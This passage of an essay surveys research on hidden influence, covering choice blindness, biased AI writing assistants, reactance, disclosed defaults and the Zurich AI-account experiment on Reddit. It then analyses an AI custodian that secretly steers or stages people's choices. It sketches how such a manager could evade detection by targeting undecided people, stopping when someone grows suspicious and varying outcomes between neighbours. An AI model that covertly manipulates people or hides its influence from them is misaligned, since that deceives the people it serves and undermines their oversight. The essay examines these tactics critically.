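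| | Colour photographs (41 people) | Black-and-white faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that people picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Ordinary pairs that people wrongly picked out | 3% | 9% |

Participants' pupils widened after swaps even when they said nothing. Those who had kept quiet said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, the computer had made an error, or the changes were part of the experiment. When the first photograph was swapped, ten of the 41 people spoke up, but 31 picked out that pair later.

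Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that people had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. Most of the evidence for that figure comes from the colour photographs. The estimate for the faces, which are closer to the 2005 experiment, was only 29%, and guessing would account for some of that. But people later picked out only 53% of the swapped faces they *had* complained about, so the sheet was a poor test of what they had noticed. If we correct roughly for both problems, people noticed perhaps half of the unreported face swaps. Working out afterwards that a picture must have been swapped is also not quite the same as noticing it at the time.

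Choice blindness therefore looks partly like a reluctance to complain. If so, people know their own choices better than the effect suggests, but they may still not expose a steered choice. A resident who thinks "I must have ticked the wrong box" has noticed that he got the wrong house, but not that anyone is steering him.

### What makes detection more likely

In the 2005 experiment, people noticed more swaps when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. Making the faces less alike didn't help them notice in that study, though it did in the later one with faces. In both of Grassi and colleagues' experiments, people were more likely to report a swap if they had been sure of their choice. This fits the finding that nudges work best on the undecided, and it suggests that the people who are easiest to steer may also be the least likely to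 object.

The evidence is mixed on whether people notice more when they care about a choice. A chance of winning a fifty-euro coupon made no clear difference. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* (2014), adolescents noticed about 10% of swaps at the time whether or not the choice was relevant to them, though more than half said afterwards that they had noticed. But Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps, and another in which people caught nearly all the changes to their answers about their own cheating and similar misdeeds. Familiarity and strong opinions may improve detection more than a prize does.

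*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018) reports an experiment in which researchers altered 119 people's identifications of a person they had seen. People noticed 61% of the changes at some point but only 19% immediately. A warning led them to notice changes sooner but did not increase the number they noticed. Noticing sooner could matter a great deal to a witness who has yet to sign a statement, but it would be of little use to a resident who had already moved in.

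### Writing and talking with a biased AI

An AI system can steer people while they are still putting their thoughts into words, when they have less of an original intention to compare the result with. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that suggested continuations favouring one side. Those people's texts moved towards that side, as did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Many had not noticed that the assistant was slanted or that it had influenced them.

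Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. Most participants were again unaware of the bias and of its influence. Writing with the assistant changed people's attitudes more than reading the same kind of suggestions in a list, so the act of writing seems to add to the effect. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift.

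That result resembles the findings on disclosed defaults. A warning can tell people that they are being steered and in which direction, but they still can't see what they would have written alone. Some people don't take in a warning at all, as the failed disclosure checks in the default experiments showed. Weak evidence suggests that general knowledge of AI helps. In a 2025 study of conversations with politically biased models, Jillian Fisher and colleagues found that people who knew more about AI were influenced slightly less, but this is a correlation that other differences between people may explain.

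Labels that only identify a text as AI-generated give less information than a warning about bias. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some arguments were labelled as written by an AI, some as written by a human expert, and some had no label. The arguments moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far people's views moved. This is partly unsurprising, because a good argument is equally good whoever wrote it. A label would protect autonomy better if it stated who had chosen the conclusion and why.

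### Buttons that do too little

People seem better at suspecting that a control is weak when the content they rejected keeps coming back. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy group, published *Does This Button Work?*, a study of YouTube's buttons for rejecting recommendations. More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a video. For most of them, pressing it sent YouTube the signal for one of its own feedback options, but for a control group it sent nothing. Compared with that group, "Not interested" prevented 11% of unwanted recommendations, "Dislike" 12%, removing a video from the watch history 29%, and "Don't recommend channel" 43%.

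Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 users, and about 39% of those who had used YouTube's controls felt that the controls had made no difference. For the weaker buttons, this was nearly true. As with other feed settings, users could only suspect this, since they couldn't see what would have appeared otherwise, and Mozilla needed a control group to find out.

A later test found the buttons more effective. Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick (2024) created automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to get rid of it. Pressing "Not interested" repeatedly removed 88% of the topic's videos from the home page on average, though nothing they tried had much effect on the recommendations beside a video. The gap between 11% and 88% probably reflects differences between the tests. An account that repeatedly rejects its only interest gives YouTube a much clearer signal than a person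 with many interests who presses the button occasionally. YouTube may also have changed its system between the tests.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American users, and 44% didn't know that the "Not interested" button existed. That button might have worked for them, unlike the ones other people pressed to little effect.

### A year of managed choices

Most experiments on awareness last less than an hour. A resident who lives under the housing office for years has many more opportunities to catch it out. Suppose he makes *n* managed choices and has the same probability *p* of detecting the management in each, independently of the others. His chance of missing it once is 1 − *p*, and his chance of missing it every time is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of at least one detection is:

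P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With one managed choice a day, this gives:

| Chance of detection per choice | After one year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 31% |

Some people are more observant than others, so the formula, which assumes that everyone is equally observant, overestimates how many will eventually notice that they are being steered. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), sixty people each saw three swaps of neutral faces and detected about 34% of them. If everyone had the same independent chance of detecting each swap, about 17 people would have missed all three, but 27 did. The gap can be larger over a long period. Suppose half the residents detect 2% of managed choices and the other half never detect any. The average is still 1%, but after a year of one managed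 choice a day, only about 50% of residents will have noticed something, instead of the 97% expected if everyone detected 1%.

Noticing once may not be enough either. The participants who blamed a wrong key press had noticed something and explained it away. If the resident needs three incidents before he concludes that he is being steered, and has a 1% chance of noticing each steered choice, his chance of reaching that conclusion within a year falls from 97% to about 71%.

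Suspicion, by contrast, makes people more likely to notice. Johansson and colleagues point out that people who catch one swap begin to look for others, so the researchers also analysed their data without the trials that followed a first detection. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014), the share of people who noticed rose from 35% for the first alteration to 40% for the second and 47% for the third. Repetition can make people harder to fool, as when a player replays a story with a false branch.

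Shared experience raises the odds much further. If a hundred residents each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing at each choice, any one of them has a 4% chance of noticing within a year, but the chance that at least one will is 97%. The others benefit only if the one who notices tells them and they believe him. Residents who talk can also discover things that none of them could detect alone, such as that all three doors lead to the hill house.

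However, steering many people doesn't guarantee exposure. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly had AI-run accounts post more than a thousand comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. According to the researchers' draft paper, no user raised the suspicion that an AI was writing the comments. The forum's members learned of it because the researchers told the moderators, and they were angry. If each comment had even a 0.3% chance of leading someone to voice that suspicion publicly, at least one person would very probably have done so. Readers may still have had private doubts, and a disguised author is only one of the things they could have detected.

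A capable manager could also push *p* down on purpose. It could steer people mainly when they were undecided, stop when someone became suspicious, and give neighbours different outcomes so that comparing notes told them little. The formula then has to allow a different probability for each choice:

P(at least one detection) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose the resident's chance of detecting the steering in each daily choice, *p*, is 1 in 1,000 in the first year, and the manager learns enough to halve it every year. The chance that the resident ever detects anything never exceeds about 52%, however long he lives there. If *p* stayed constant, that chance would approach certainty. The halving is only an assumption, but it shows that detection becomes almost certain over time only if the resident improves at least nearly as fast as the manager does.

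A cautious manager would have to give up any steering that people might notice. It would also have to worry about auditors, talkative employees and written records, which could expose it however unobservant the resident was. The resident could also run a fairly easy test by tossing a coin for some of his choices, writing down what he asked for and what he got, and checking whether the two are related. This could expose a choice whose outcome was fixed in advance, unless the manager knew about the coin and let those choices through. It wouldn't detect a manager that had changed what he wanted, because the coin would be determining his choices in the test.

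## How people react when they find out

Suppose the resident's coin tosses and notebook show him that what he asks for has no effect on what he gets. He may be furious, or he may shrug and go back to his garden. According to the best-known theory of such reactions, his response depends a lot on what he believed he was free to do before he found out.

### From a threatened freedom to a reaction

Jack Brehm set out the theory in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966). In his account, reactance develops in four steps:

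1. *Freedom*: the person believes he can do something. The resident thinks he can live in any of the three houses.
2. *Importance*: the freedom matters to him. A resident who longs to fish before breakfast cares more about the river house than one who would be happy anywhere.
3. *Threat*: someone puts pressure on the freedom or removes it. The threat is greater if it covers more of his options, or if it suggests that other freedoms will go next.
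4. *Restoration*: he tries to get the freedom back. He may do exactly what someone is discouraging, want it more than before, turn on whoever is responsible, or defy them over something else.

In an early experiment by Brehm and colleagues, students rated several records and expected to receive one as a gift. Some thought they would choose it themselves, and others thought the experimenter would choose. Both groups later learned that the record they had ranked third had not arrived. The students who had expected to choose tended to like the missing record more than before, while the others did not.

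People can miss a freedom they only thought they had. The resident at the three doors never had a choice of house, but he believed he did, so the theory predicts reactance when he sees the floor plan. A resident whom the office had assigned to the hill would have less to react to. If this is right, discovering that a choice was illusory is painful because the illusion led the person to expect a real one.

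Brehm inferred reactance from what people did, because he doubted that anyone could measure it directly. James Dillard and Lijiang Shen tried to measure it in 2005, in the research that produced the four questions about threats to freedom. Students read messages urging them to floss or drink less, some of which used bossy language. They then rated their anger and wrote down their thoughts, and the researchers counted the thoughts that were critical of the message. Dillard and Shen compared statistical models that treated reactance as only anger, only negative thoughts, both acting separately, or both as parts of a single reaction. The last model fit best. Stephen Rains reached the same conclusion in 2013, when he combined the results of twenty studies.

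A person can see a threat to their freedom without feeling reactance. This apparently happened in the donation experiment, where people noticed the push towards the charity but hardly minded it.

### Leaving a plan one would have joined

According to *Transparent defaulting*, some writers expect that people who realise a default has influenced them will retaliate by opting out. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, found signs of this among 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States. The students imagined working for a firm that offered a savings account that paid an attractive interest rate but locked the money away for ten years. They could decide each month how much to save, or be in a plan that put aside 8% of their salary until they cancelled it.

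Some students decided whether to join the plan, without any government involvement. The rest learned that the government required employers to enrol everyone in it, and decided whether to leave. Half of this second group said how they felt about the policy before deciding.

| Share who wanted to be in the plan | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could join, no government involvement | 74% | 79% | 78% |
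| Enrolled by the government, decided first | 55% | 68% | 65% |
| Enrolled by the government, gave their opinion first | 42% | 70% | 60% |

Defaults normally attract people to an option, but this one seems to have driven some away. The plan was the same in every row, and students who had joined it could cancel just as easily. Arad and Rubinstein suggest reactance as an explanation. Among the students who would have joined by themselves, between 26% (in Israel) and 59% (in Germany) viewed automatic enrolment by the government negatively, although it would have put them in a plan they wanted.

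In Germany, fewer students stayed when they had given their opinion of the policy first. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25, but the other two countries showed no clear difference, so the German result may mean little. If it is real, asking people to judge a policy could provoke some of the resistance that researchers then observe.

Opting out of an imaginary plan takes one click and has no consequences. When the British government made employers enrol their staff in real pensions from 2012, only about one employee in ten opted out. The other nine weren't necessarily happy about it. Some may have resented the policy but not enough to fill in a form, or not enough to give up the employer's contribution.

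To find out why people object, Arad and Rubinstein asked students in Germany, Israel and the United States about a government that made workplace cafeterias play background music that unconsciously leads people to eat better. Between 31% and 45% of the students disliked the idea, though almost all of them agreed with its aim. A majority in each country preferred green labels on healthy food, even if the labels worked less well. Worries about manipulation best explained the opposition in Germany and Israel, while the fear that the government would later influence more controversial choices mattered in Israel and the United States. That fear closely resembles Brehm's idea that a threat grows when it seems to imply further threats. Students in Israel and the United States objected less when an employer introduced the music, so the reaction depends partly on who is steering.

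Simon Hedlin and Cass Sunstein's *Does Active Choosing Promote Green Energy Use?* (2016) reports a similar pattern among 1,245 people who considered imaginary energy contracts. More of them got green energy when they had to choose between two suppliers than when they were automatically enrolled with the green one and could opt out. Having to choose made people feel guilty about refusing, and the guiltier they felt, the more likely they were to enrol. Automatic enrolment made people feel less guilty, and many more opted out when green energy cost more. People also approved less of the green default than of the standard one, but only when green energy cost extra. Hedlin and Sunstein read this as a sign of reactance.

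However, people may simply dislike paying more and approve less of anything that makes them pay more. The result also conflicts with Michaelsen and colleagues' experiments on rental flats, where people chose far more green appliances under opt-out than under active choice, even though the appliances raised the rent. Green defaults evidently don't always backfire when they cost people money.

The clearest case with real money comes from New York taxis, where a screen suggests several tips to passengers who pay by card. *Default Tips* (2014), by Kareem Haggag and Giovanni Paci, analysed more than 13 million rides. Higher suggestions raised the average tip but also led more passengers to leave no tip on the card. Some of these passengers may have tipped in cash, but the rest apparently responded to the push for more by giving nothing. *Is guilt a good motivator for pro-social behaviour?* (2015)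 also uses the taxis to illustrate reactance. A company that looked only at average tips would have missed the passengers annoyed by the higher suggestions.

### Who resists, and when

The average could hide a similar split when a nudge comes with an explanation. Bruns and colleagues looked for one in the Rotterdam climate experiment and found no evidence that reactance changed how students responded to disclosure. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, looked again with a larger online sample and recorded how long people took to decide. Like most earlier researchers, they found that disclosure did no harm on average. But people who took longer were more likely to keep the default when they knew about it, though the more reactant of them left it more often.

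In Schütze and colleagues' 2023 working paper, 623 participants divided ten euros between themselves and an environmental foundation, knowing that one decision in ten would be carried out. For three of the five groups, the form was preset to donate all ten euros. Two of these groups also read that scientific findings lay behind the preselected amount, which was meant to bring in as much money as possible. One group saw this sentence in ordinary type and the other in bold. The table shows how many people gave everything.

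| | No message | Message | Message in bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 19.4% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Faster half | 24.6% | 26.7% | 24.2% |
| Slower half | 13.3% | 30.4% | 28.8% |

Among the slower people, 8 of 60 gave everything without the message and 17 of 56 did so with it. This doesn't show that thinking about a disclosed nudge leads people to approve of it, because the experimenters didn't assign anyone to think longer. Reading the message takes time, especially for people who take it seriously, so the slower half of the group given the message may contain more of the careful readers. The faster half may have shown no effect because many of them skipped the message.

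After the decision, participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they generally dislike being told what to do, a tendency called trait reactance. In the working paper, more reactant people who took longer to decide were less likely to keep the default, with or without the message. There was no reliable sign that the message changed how reactance affected keeping the default. The only hint of such an effect was that reactant people who took longer gave less on average when the message was in bold.

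The data suggest that some people resist a preselected donation when they stop to think about it, but they give only weak evidence that telling people about the nudge provokes them. The default also had little effect, so there was little to resist. People gave €4.27 on average with the undisclosed default and €4.13 with no default.

People who learn about a default may try to take the decision back rather than simply refuse or get angry. In a series of small studies reported on a conference poster, *Improving End-of-Life*, Chew, Fridman and Gneezy asked people what they would want in matters such as life-sustaining treatment, then told some of them that a default already existed. People whose preference differed from the default became more interested in learning how to record their own wishes. Chew and colleagues attribute this partly to reactance, but there is also a practical reason, because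 someone who doesn't want a ventilator has to do some paperwork if the hospital will otherwise use one.

### Hearing about it first or last

In all these studies, people knew about the steering when they chose. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (Steffel, Williams and Pogacar, 2016) compared this with finding out afterwards. In the study, 817 people imagined choosing energy-saving features for a flat. They all knew from the start why the landlord wanted tenants to take these features, which was either to help the environment or to get a tax break. The landlord also explained how the default was meant to influence them, to some before they chose and to others only afterwards.

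Timing made no reliable difference to how many features people chose. It did affect their opinion of him. On a seven-point scale, they rated his behaviour as more ethical if he had explained the default first (4.98 against 4.42). They were also more willing to deal with him again:

| Landlord's motive | Explained before the choice | Explained after the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the environment | 5.29 | 4.20 |
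| Getting a tax break | 4.14 | 3.71 |

The landlord with the nobler motive had more goodwill to lose by explaining it late. When he did, people were about as willing to deal with him as with a landlord who said at the start that he wanted a tax break.

People can also resist what they know someone wants them to choose and still be influenced by the default. In the experiment by Steffel and colleagues in which disclosure put people off luxury features, the average number chosen fell from 6.12 to 4.88, whether people had to add the features or remove them. They seem to have held back from giving the landlord what he wanted, while the default influenced them as much as before.

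Because everyone in the experiment on timing eventually got an explanation, the results can't show whether telling people early improves the landlord's reputation or telling them late damages it. *Downstream consequences of disclosing defaults* settles this using a decision with real consequences. Participants in an online study could agree to fill in an extra questionnaire without pay, on a form with "agree" already selected. Some learned about the default before they chose, some afterwards, and some never. They then rated how fair, honest or manipulative the person behind the request seemed.

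People who found out afterwards gave the lowest ratings, about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale below those who had known beforehand. Those who never found out gave almost the same ratings as those who had known. A housing office that cares about its reputation therefore gains nothing by keeping quiet about the tick, and risks lower ratings if people find out. Explaining the tick didn't weaken the default, so any chance of discovery is a reason to explain it at the start.

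The people who felt worse about the researchers did little about it. In an earlier experiment in the same article, only 10 of 415 people changed their answer when they got a second chance. But the form had preselected each person's earlier answer, so inertia may have kept people from changing it even when they were annoyed. In the main experiment, people who learned the truth late were no less likely to leave their email address for another unpaid study. They also had little to resent, since the task was only a few minutes' unpaid work. According to the article, reactions are likely to be stronger to governments and companies, whose influence people are less willing to tolerate, and to choices that require a greater sacrifice.

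The second experiment also excluded an unusually large number of people from its analysis, because more than half of those who completed it failed an attention check. The ratings therefore describe people who read instructions carefully, and they may be more likely than others to mind what they find out.

### Being asked when nothing can change

Suppose a housing office also invites residents to a meeting about where to build a new laundry, after signing the contract for a site beside the station. Fairness researchers call the chance to express one's views *voice*, and they have studied what happens when voice has no influence.

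In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had 179 students do a task with a goal set by the experimenter. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer make a difference, and the rest not at all. Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it was fairer than those who had no say did.

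The feeling of having some control explained part of the benefit. The rest may come from what people infer about their standing when they are heard. Someone who asks for a person's opinion and listens to it treats her as a person whose opinion counts, even if the decision stays the same. This may also explain why late voice led Lind and colleagues' students to judge the procedure fairer, while the students who picked between two identical envelopes, with nobody listening to them, got no clear sense of control. The two groups were also answering different questions, and a person can think a procedure was fair without feeling that she determined the result.

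This is encouraging for an office that holds an honest meeting, but it doesn't justify sham consultation. The students who spoke late knew the experimenter had already set the goal. If the office tells residents that the laundry will go beside the station and asks what they think of the plan, it is doing roughly what Lind and colleagues did. But if it pretends the site is still undecided, it creates an expectation that they may later find is false.

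Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that having a say can make people less satisfied with a bad outcome. They studied people who received disappointing pay for their work. Those who had been able to express an opinion were generally more satisfied than those who had not. But among people who learned that a fellow worker also thought the pay was unfair, those who had been able to express an opinion were less satisfied. Folger called this the frustration effect. People who have spoken up without result can tell themselves they were asking too much, unless a colleague agrees that the pay was unfair.

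In *When Employees Stop Talking and Start Fighting* (2012), Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel studied what they call pseudo voice, where managers give employees a chance to speak without intending to consider what they hear. In a survey, employees who suspected their managers of this tended to speak up less, and there was more conflict among colleagues. A survey can't establish which came first, since members of a quarrelsome team may be quicker to suspect their manager, and a manager may stop listening to people who constantly quarrel. But it is plausible that people who learn that speaking up is useless will settle their disagreements in other ways.

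On this evidence, having a say soothes people when they believe that someone is listening, can accept the result and have not been misled about what they might change. The laundry meeting could go well if the residents don't much mind walking to the station and the office explains why the other sites were too expensive. It is likely to backfire if they wanted the laundry on the hill and then learn that their neighbours did too and that the contract is dated a week before the meeting. Repetition probably makes this worse, because a resident who loses one argument may think he argued badly, but neighbours who have lost ten in a row will start to suspect the office.

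### Restrictions people fight and restrictions they accept

The angry residents might campaign against the laundry, or they might decide after a month that the walk does them good. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons argue that the response depends on how final a restriction seems. People resist a restriction they think they might still escape, but when they are sure it will come into force, they tend to rationalise it by finding reasons to think that it is a good thing or that they never cared much about what they are losing.

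In one experiment, people read that experts recommended lower speed limits in cities. Some were told that the government would definitely introduce them, and others that it probably would, with a small chance that it would not. Compared with people who read nothing about the government's plans, those who thought the law was certain favoured it more, and those who thought it was only likely favoured it less. In another experiment, about a ban on using phones while driving, people attached less importance to the freedom they were losing if the ban was certain, and more if there was some doubt.

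These were small experiments in which people read a few sentences, so a large direct replication would be useful. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin looked for rationalisation outside the laboratory, using a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario and the start of Donald Trump's first presidency. In each case, people rationalised the new situation more in the days just after it began than in the days just before, even though the policies themselves had not changed and people had known for some time that they were coming. These findings support the acceptance half of the theory, that people adjust their attitudes to what they have to live with, but provide little evidence about whether a small chance of escape makes people resist more.

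Brehm's experiment with the records partly conflicts with this account. The missing record was definitely gone, so the students should have decided they didn't want it, but they wanted it more. The timing might explain this, since the students gave their ratings soon after losing a choice they had been promised and had little time to get used to the loss. In 1975, Camille Wortman and Brehm similarly proposed that people who expected to have control first fight to get it back, and become passive only after repeated failures convince them that it is hopeless.

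Passivity and rationalisation are different states that look alike from outside. One resident stops complaining because he has come to like the hill. His neighbour, who still thinks about the river every morning, stops because complaining never worked. Both might say yes if a researcher asked whether they accepted the arrangement.

This makes it hard to treat calm after a discovery as approval. Laurin and colleagues' results suggest that when the floor plan came out, the office would probably get fewer complaints if it made the plan seem final and refused all appeals than if it promised to reconsider. But promising to reconsider would give residents more control, which is partly why they would complain more.

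### Two experiments that came to light

In January 2012, researchers at Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their feeds for a week to test whether emotions spread through a social network. They showed some users fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others fewer containing negative words. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly less positively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote slightly less negatively. The effect was about one word in a thousand.

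Nobody had told the users about the experiment, and most people learned of it only after Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published the results in June 2014. Newspapers in many countries covered it, privacy campaigners complained to regulators, and Kramer apologised for the anxiety it had caused. The journal added a note of concern about the lack of informed consent.

The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit caused similar anger when the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. Some of the AI-run accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another AI model had guessed people's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts, so that the accounts could tailor their arguments. The moderators complained to the university, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

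Both cases show that exposing hidden influence can do serious damage to the people responsible. They don't show how much the typical person resented it, because people who write angry posts are not a random sample of those affected. If 1% of the Facebook users in the experiment had each written one post about it, there would have been nearly 7,000 posts, enough to suggest widespread anger even though the other 99% had said nothing. Hardly any of the critics could know whether they had been among the 689,003 users in the experiment. Most were reacting to the idea of such an experiment, much as people react to an imagined nudge, and imagined nudges seem to bother people more than real ones do.

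Readers' comments were also more varied than the headlines. In *Unexpected Expectations* (2020), Blake Hallinan, Jed Brubaker and Casey Fiesler studied comments on news articles about the Facebook experiment. The manipulation disturbed many commenters, but others found it unremarkable or mocked anyone who had expected better of Facebook.

It is also unclear what the critics objected to. Facebook's software chose which posts people saw every day, and far fewer people protested. Michelle Meyer, Patrick Heck and colleagues (2019) found that people often disapprove of an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Some of the anger at Facebook may therefore have been about being experimented on. Reddit members had come to a forum for honest argument between people, and its rules banned undisclosed AI-generated comments. A user might have forgiven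 hidden persuasion and still objected to a false story about rape.

It is also hard to tell what the people who didn't complain thought. Facebook's monthly users rose from about 1.32 billion to 1.35 billion in the months after the story broke, so there was no mass departure. But even a disgusted user might have stayed to keep in touch with friends or see photographs of her grandchildren. Others never heard the news. On Reddit, a person who had publicly changed his mind after talking to one of the accounts had a reason to keep quiet, because complaining would have drawn attention to how he had been persuaded.

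To measure how resentful people typically are, researchers would have to contact a random sample of the people the accounts had answered, tell half of them what had happened, and ask everyone the same questions about how free they had felt and how much they trusted the forum. They would also need to ask again a few months later, when some people might have stopped caring or posting.

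## Whether an AI custodian could satisfy the need for autonomy

The researchers behind the Reddit accounts could only argue with people, and anyone could end the argument by closing the page. An AI custodian would have far more power. It might run the courts, the hospitals and the electricity supply, and nobody could overrule it on anything it considered essential to people's safety. Suppose it keeps people safe, and its designers also want people to feel that their lives are their own.

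### Three designs

Imagine a valley of forty thousand people with a river along one side. The custodian thinks the far bank is dangerous and wants nobody to build a bridge to it. It could manage this in three ways:

- *Disclosed limits*: The custodian announces that nobody may bridge the river and explains why. People decide everything else, from school hours to taxes, and what they decide happens.
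- *Hidden steering*: The valley's council may vote for a bridge, and if it does, builders will build one. But the custodian chooses which news people see, which engineer a councillor sits beside at dinner and how the first draft of the plan reads, and the council ends up voting for a swimming pool.
- *Staged choices*: The council votes for a bridge, and residents watch it open and drive across. In fact they are living in a simulation that the custodian runs, and no bridge exists.

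An AI custodian that discloses the limits it sets is offering people a sandboxed choice that covers their whole lives. If it steers them secretly, it is using a much more elaborate version of the unannounced default. If it stages their choices, they are like someone choosing among three doors with scenery behind them.

| Design | What people control | What the custodian must conceal |
|---|---|---|
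| Disclosed limits | Everything inside the limits | Nothing about the limits themselves, though perhaps some dangerous details |
| Hidden steering | What happens once they have decided | That it influenced the decision, how, and in which direction |
| Staged choices | Only what they see happen | That the results are not real, and anything that would reveal this |

Staged choices need the most concealment, and they need more as time passes. Once residents have driven over the bridge, the custodian has to invent a town on the other side, its people, and letters from them. If a woman marries a man from the far bank, the custodian must keep up the deception through fifty years of marriage. Hidden steering leaves much less to discover because the swimming pool and the vote are both real. To detect it, a suspicious councillor would have to work out why he changed his mind.

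Even disclosed limits may involve some secrecy. A custodian can announce that nobody may make a certain virus, but fully explaining the danger might reveal how to make it. Residents would have to take part of the reason on trust. A custodian could also combine the designs, for example by announcing the rule about the river and then quietly arranging people's news so that they come to approve of it.

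### The argument that management could be enough

Someone who thinks that a custodian could meet people's need for autonomy might argue as follows:

1. The need for autonomy is met when a person has the experience of acting by her own will.
2. Managed choices can produce that experience.
3. They can go on producing it for a lifetime, without people finding out or without lasting resentment if they do.

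If all three premises are true, a custodian could keep the decisive power and still meet everyone's need for autonomy. Hidden steering and staged choices require all three. Disclosed limits require less, because people really do control what happens within them and there is no secret to discover. Such limits could work even if the first premise is false, provided people have enough real control and can accept the limits.

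### Whether the experience is enough

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke says that his man in the locked room stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to leaving, but is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he wanted to. A defender of the first premise can accept both claims, because self-determination theory defines autonomy as volition. On that definition, the man has the autonomy he needs for as long as he enjoys the company in the room.

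The man in Locke's locked room is content only while he wants to stay, and he may want to leave once his friend falls asleep or he gets hungry. Locke's jailer can't prevent that, but an AI custodian might, for example by sending in better company whenever the man glanced at the door. He might then stay willingly for the rest of his life without ever trying the handle.

Philip Pettit's objection would apply even then. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defends the old idea that freedom is the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only because the master allows it, and the master could change his mind. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree even if the master never interferes.

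By this standard, disclosing the limits is not enough to make people free. If the custodian can redraw the boundary at any time, the residents know that their freedom depends on its discretion. They would be less dominated if they could challenge its decisions before someone independent, or if it couldn't change its own rules without their consent. But more effective checks would leave the custodian with less of the decisive power that the original description gave it.

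A defender can reply that domination is a political wrong, not an unmet psychological need. This seems fair, since the slave's position may be unjust even though he feels that his actions are his own. But then the argument's conclusion is narrower than it sounds, because a custodian could meet everyone's need for autonomy and still be a master that nobody should have to live under.

Robert Nozick's experience machine challenges the first premise more directly. In the 1989 version, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the machine can give a person any experience she wants, such as writing a great poem or loving someone who loves her back, and once inside she won't remember plugging in. Nozick asks whether she would plug in for life. He used the question to argue against the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly, but he also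 observed that people want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. If the same is true of running one's own life, staged choices don't give people what they want.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 84% of participants refused the machine in one survey and 71% in another. But about a third of those who refused in the first survey seemed to reject part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down.

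Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were mainly reluctant to give up the life they had, so he reversed the question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man explains that, because of a mix-up, your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to 72 American undergraduates, divided into three groups of 24.

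| What they learned about their life outside | Share who would leave the machine |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people valued reality above everything else, nearly all of them should have left, at least when no prison awaited them, but about half stayed. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, a preference for whatever life one already has. He returns to the reversed scenario in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) and also points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life users know that the world is virtual and can log off, so their position is closer to disclosed limits than to staged choices.

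The survey had only 24 respondents, so its result of 54% is compatible with anything from about 35% to 72% in a larger population. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected in 2011 that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know. A student who cares a great deal about reality may still stay because she cares more about her mother. Still, the basic pattern has some support from a wider group. In a version that stressed how different life outside would be, 59% of De Brigard's students chose to stay. Smith tried a similar version on people of various ages and occupations in two countries, and 71% chose to stay.

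These results suggest that if a custodian told people their lives were simulated, some would want to stay. They don't show that those who stayed would still feel autonomous. The man at the door also gives people a real and consequential choice about whether to remain in the simulation. Someone who stays after such an offer has a much better claim to be living by her own will than someone who never received one.

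Another philosopher, Dan Weijers, came close to testing felt autonomy against real autonomy, though for a different purpose. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he asked students whether a stranger called Boris should choose a life in the machine or in reality. In an early version, Boris had made autonomous decisions inside the machine, and 60% of 124 students favoured the machine for him. In a later version, Boris had only felt as if he made autonomous decisions, and Rowland's *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* gives the figure as 54.5% of 82. By a rough calculation, the true difference could be from 8 points in favour of merely felt autonomy to 20 points against it. The two groups also took the survey in different years, so we can conclude little from the comparison except that most students favoured the machine even when Boris's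 autonomy was merely felt.

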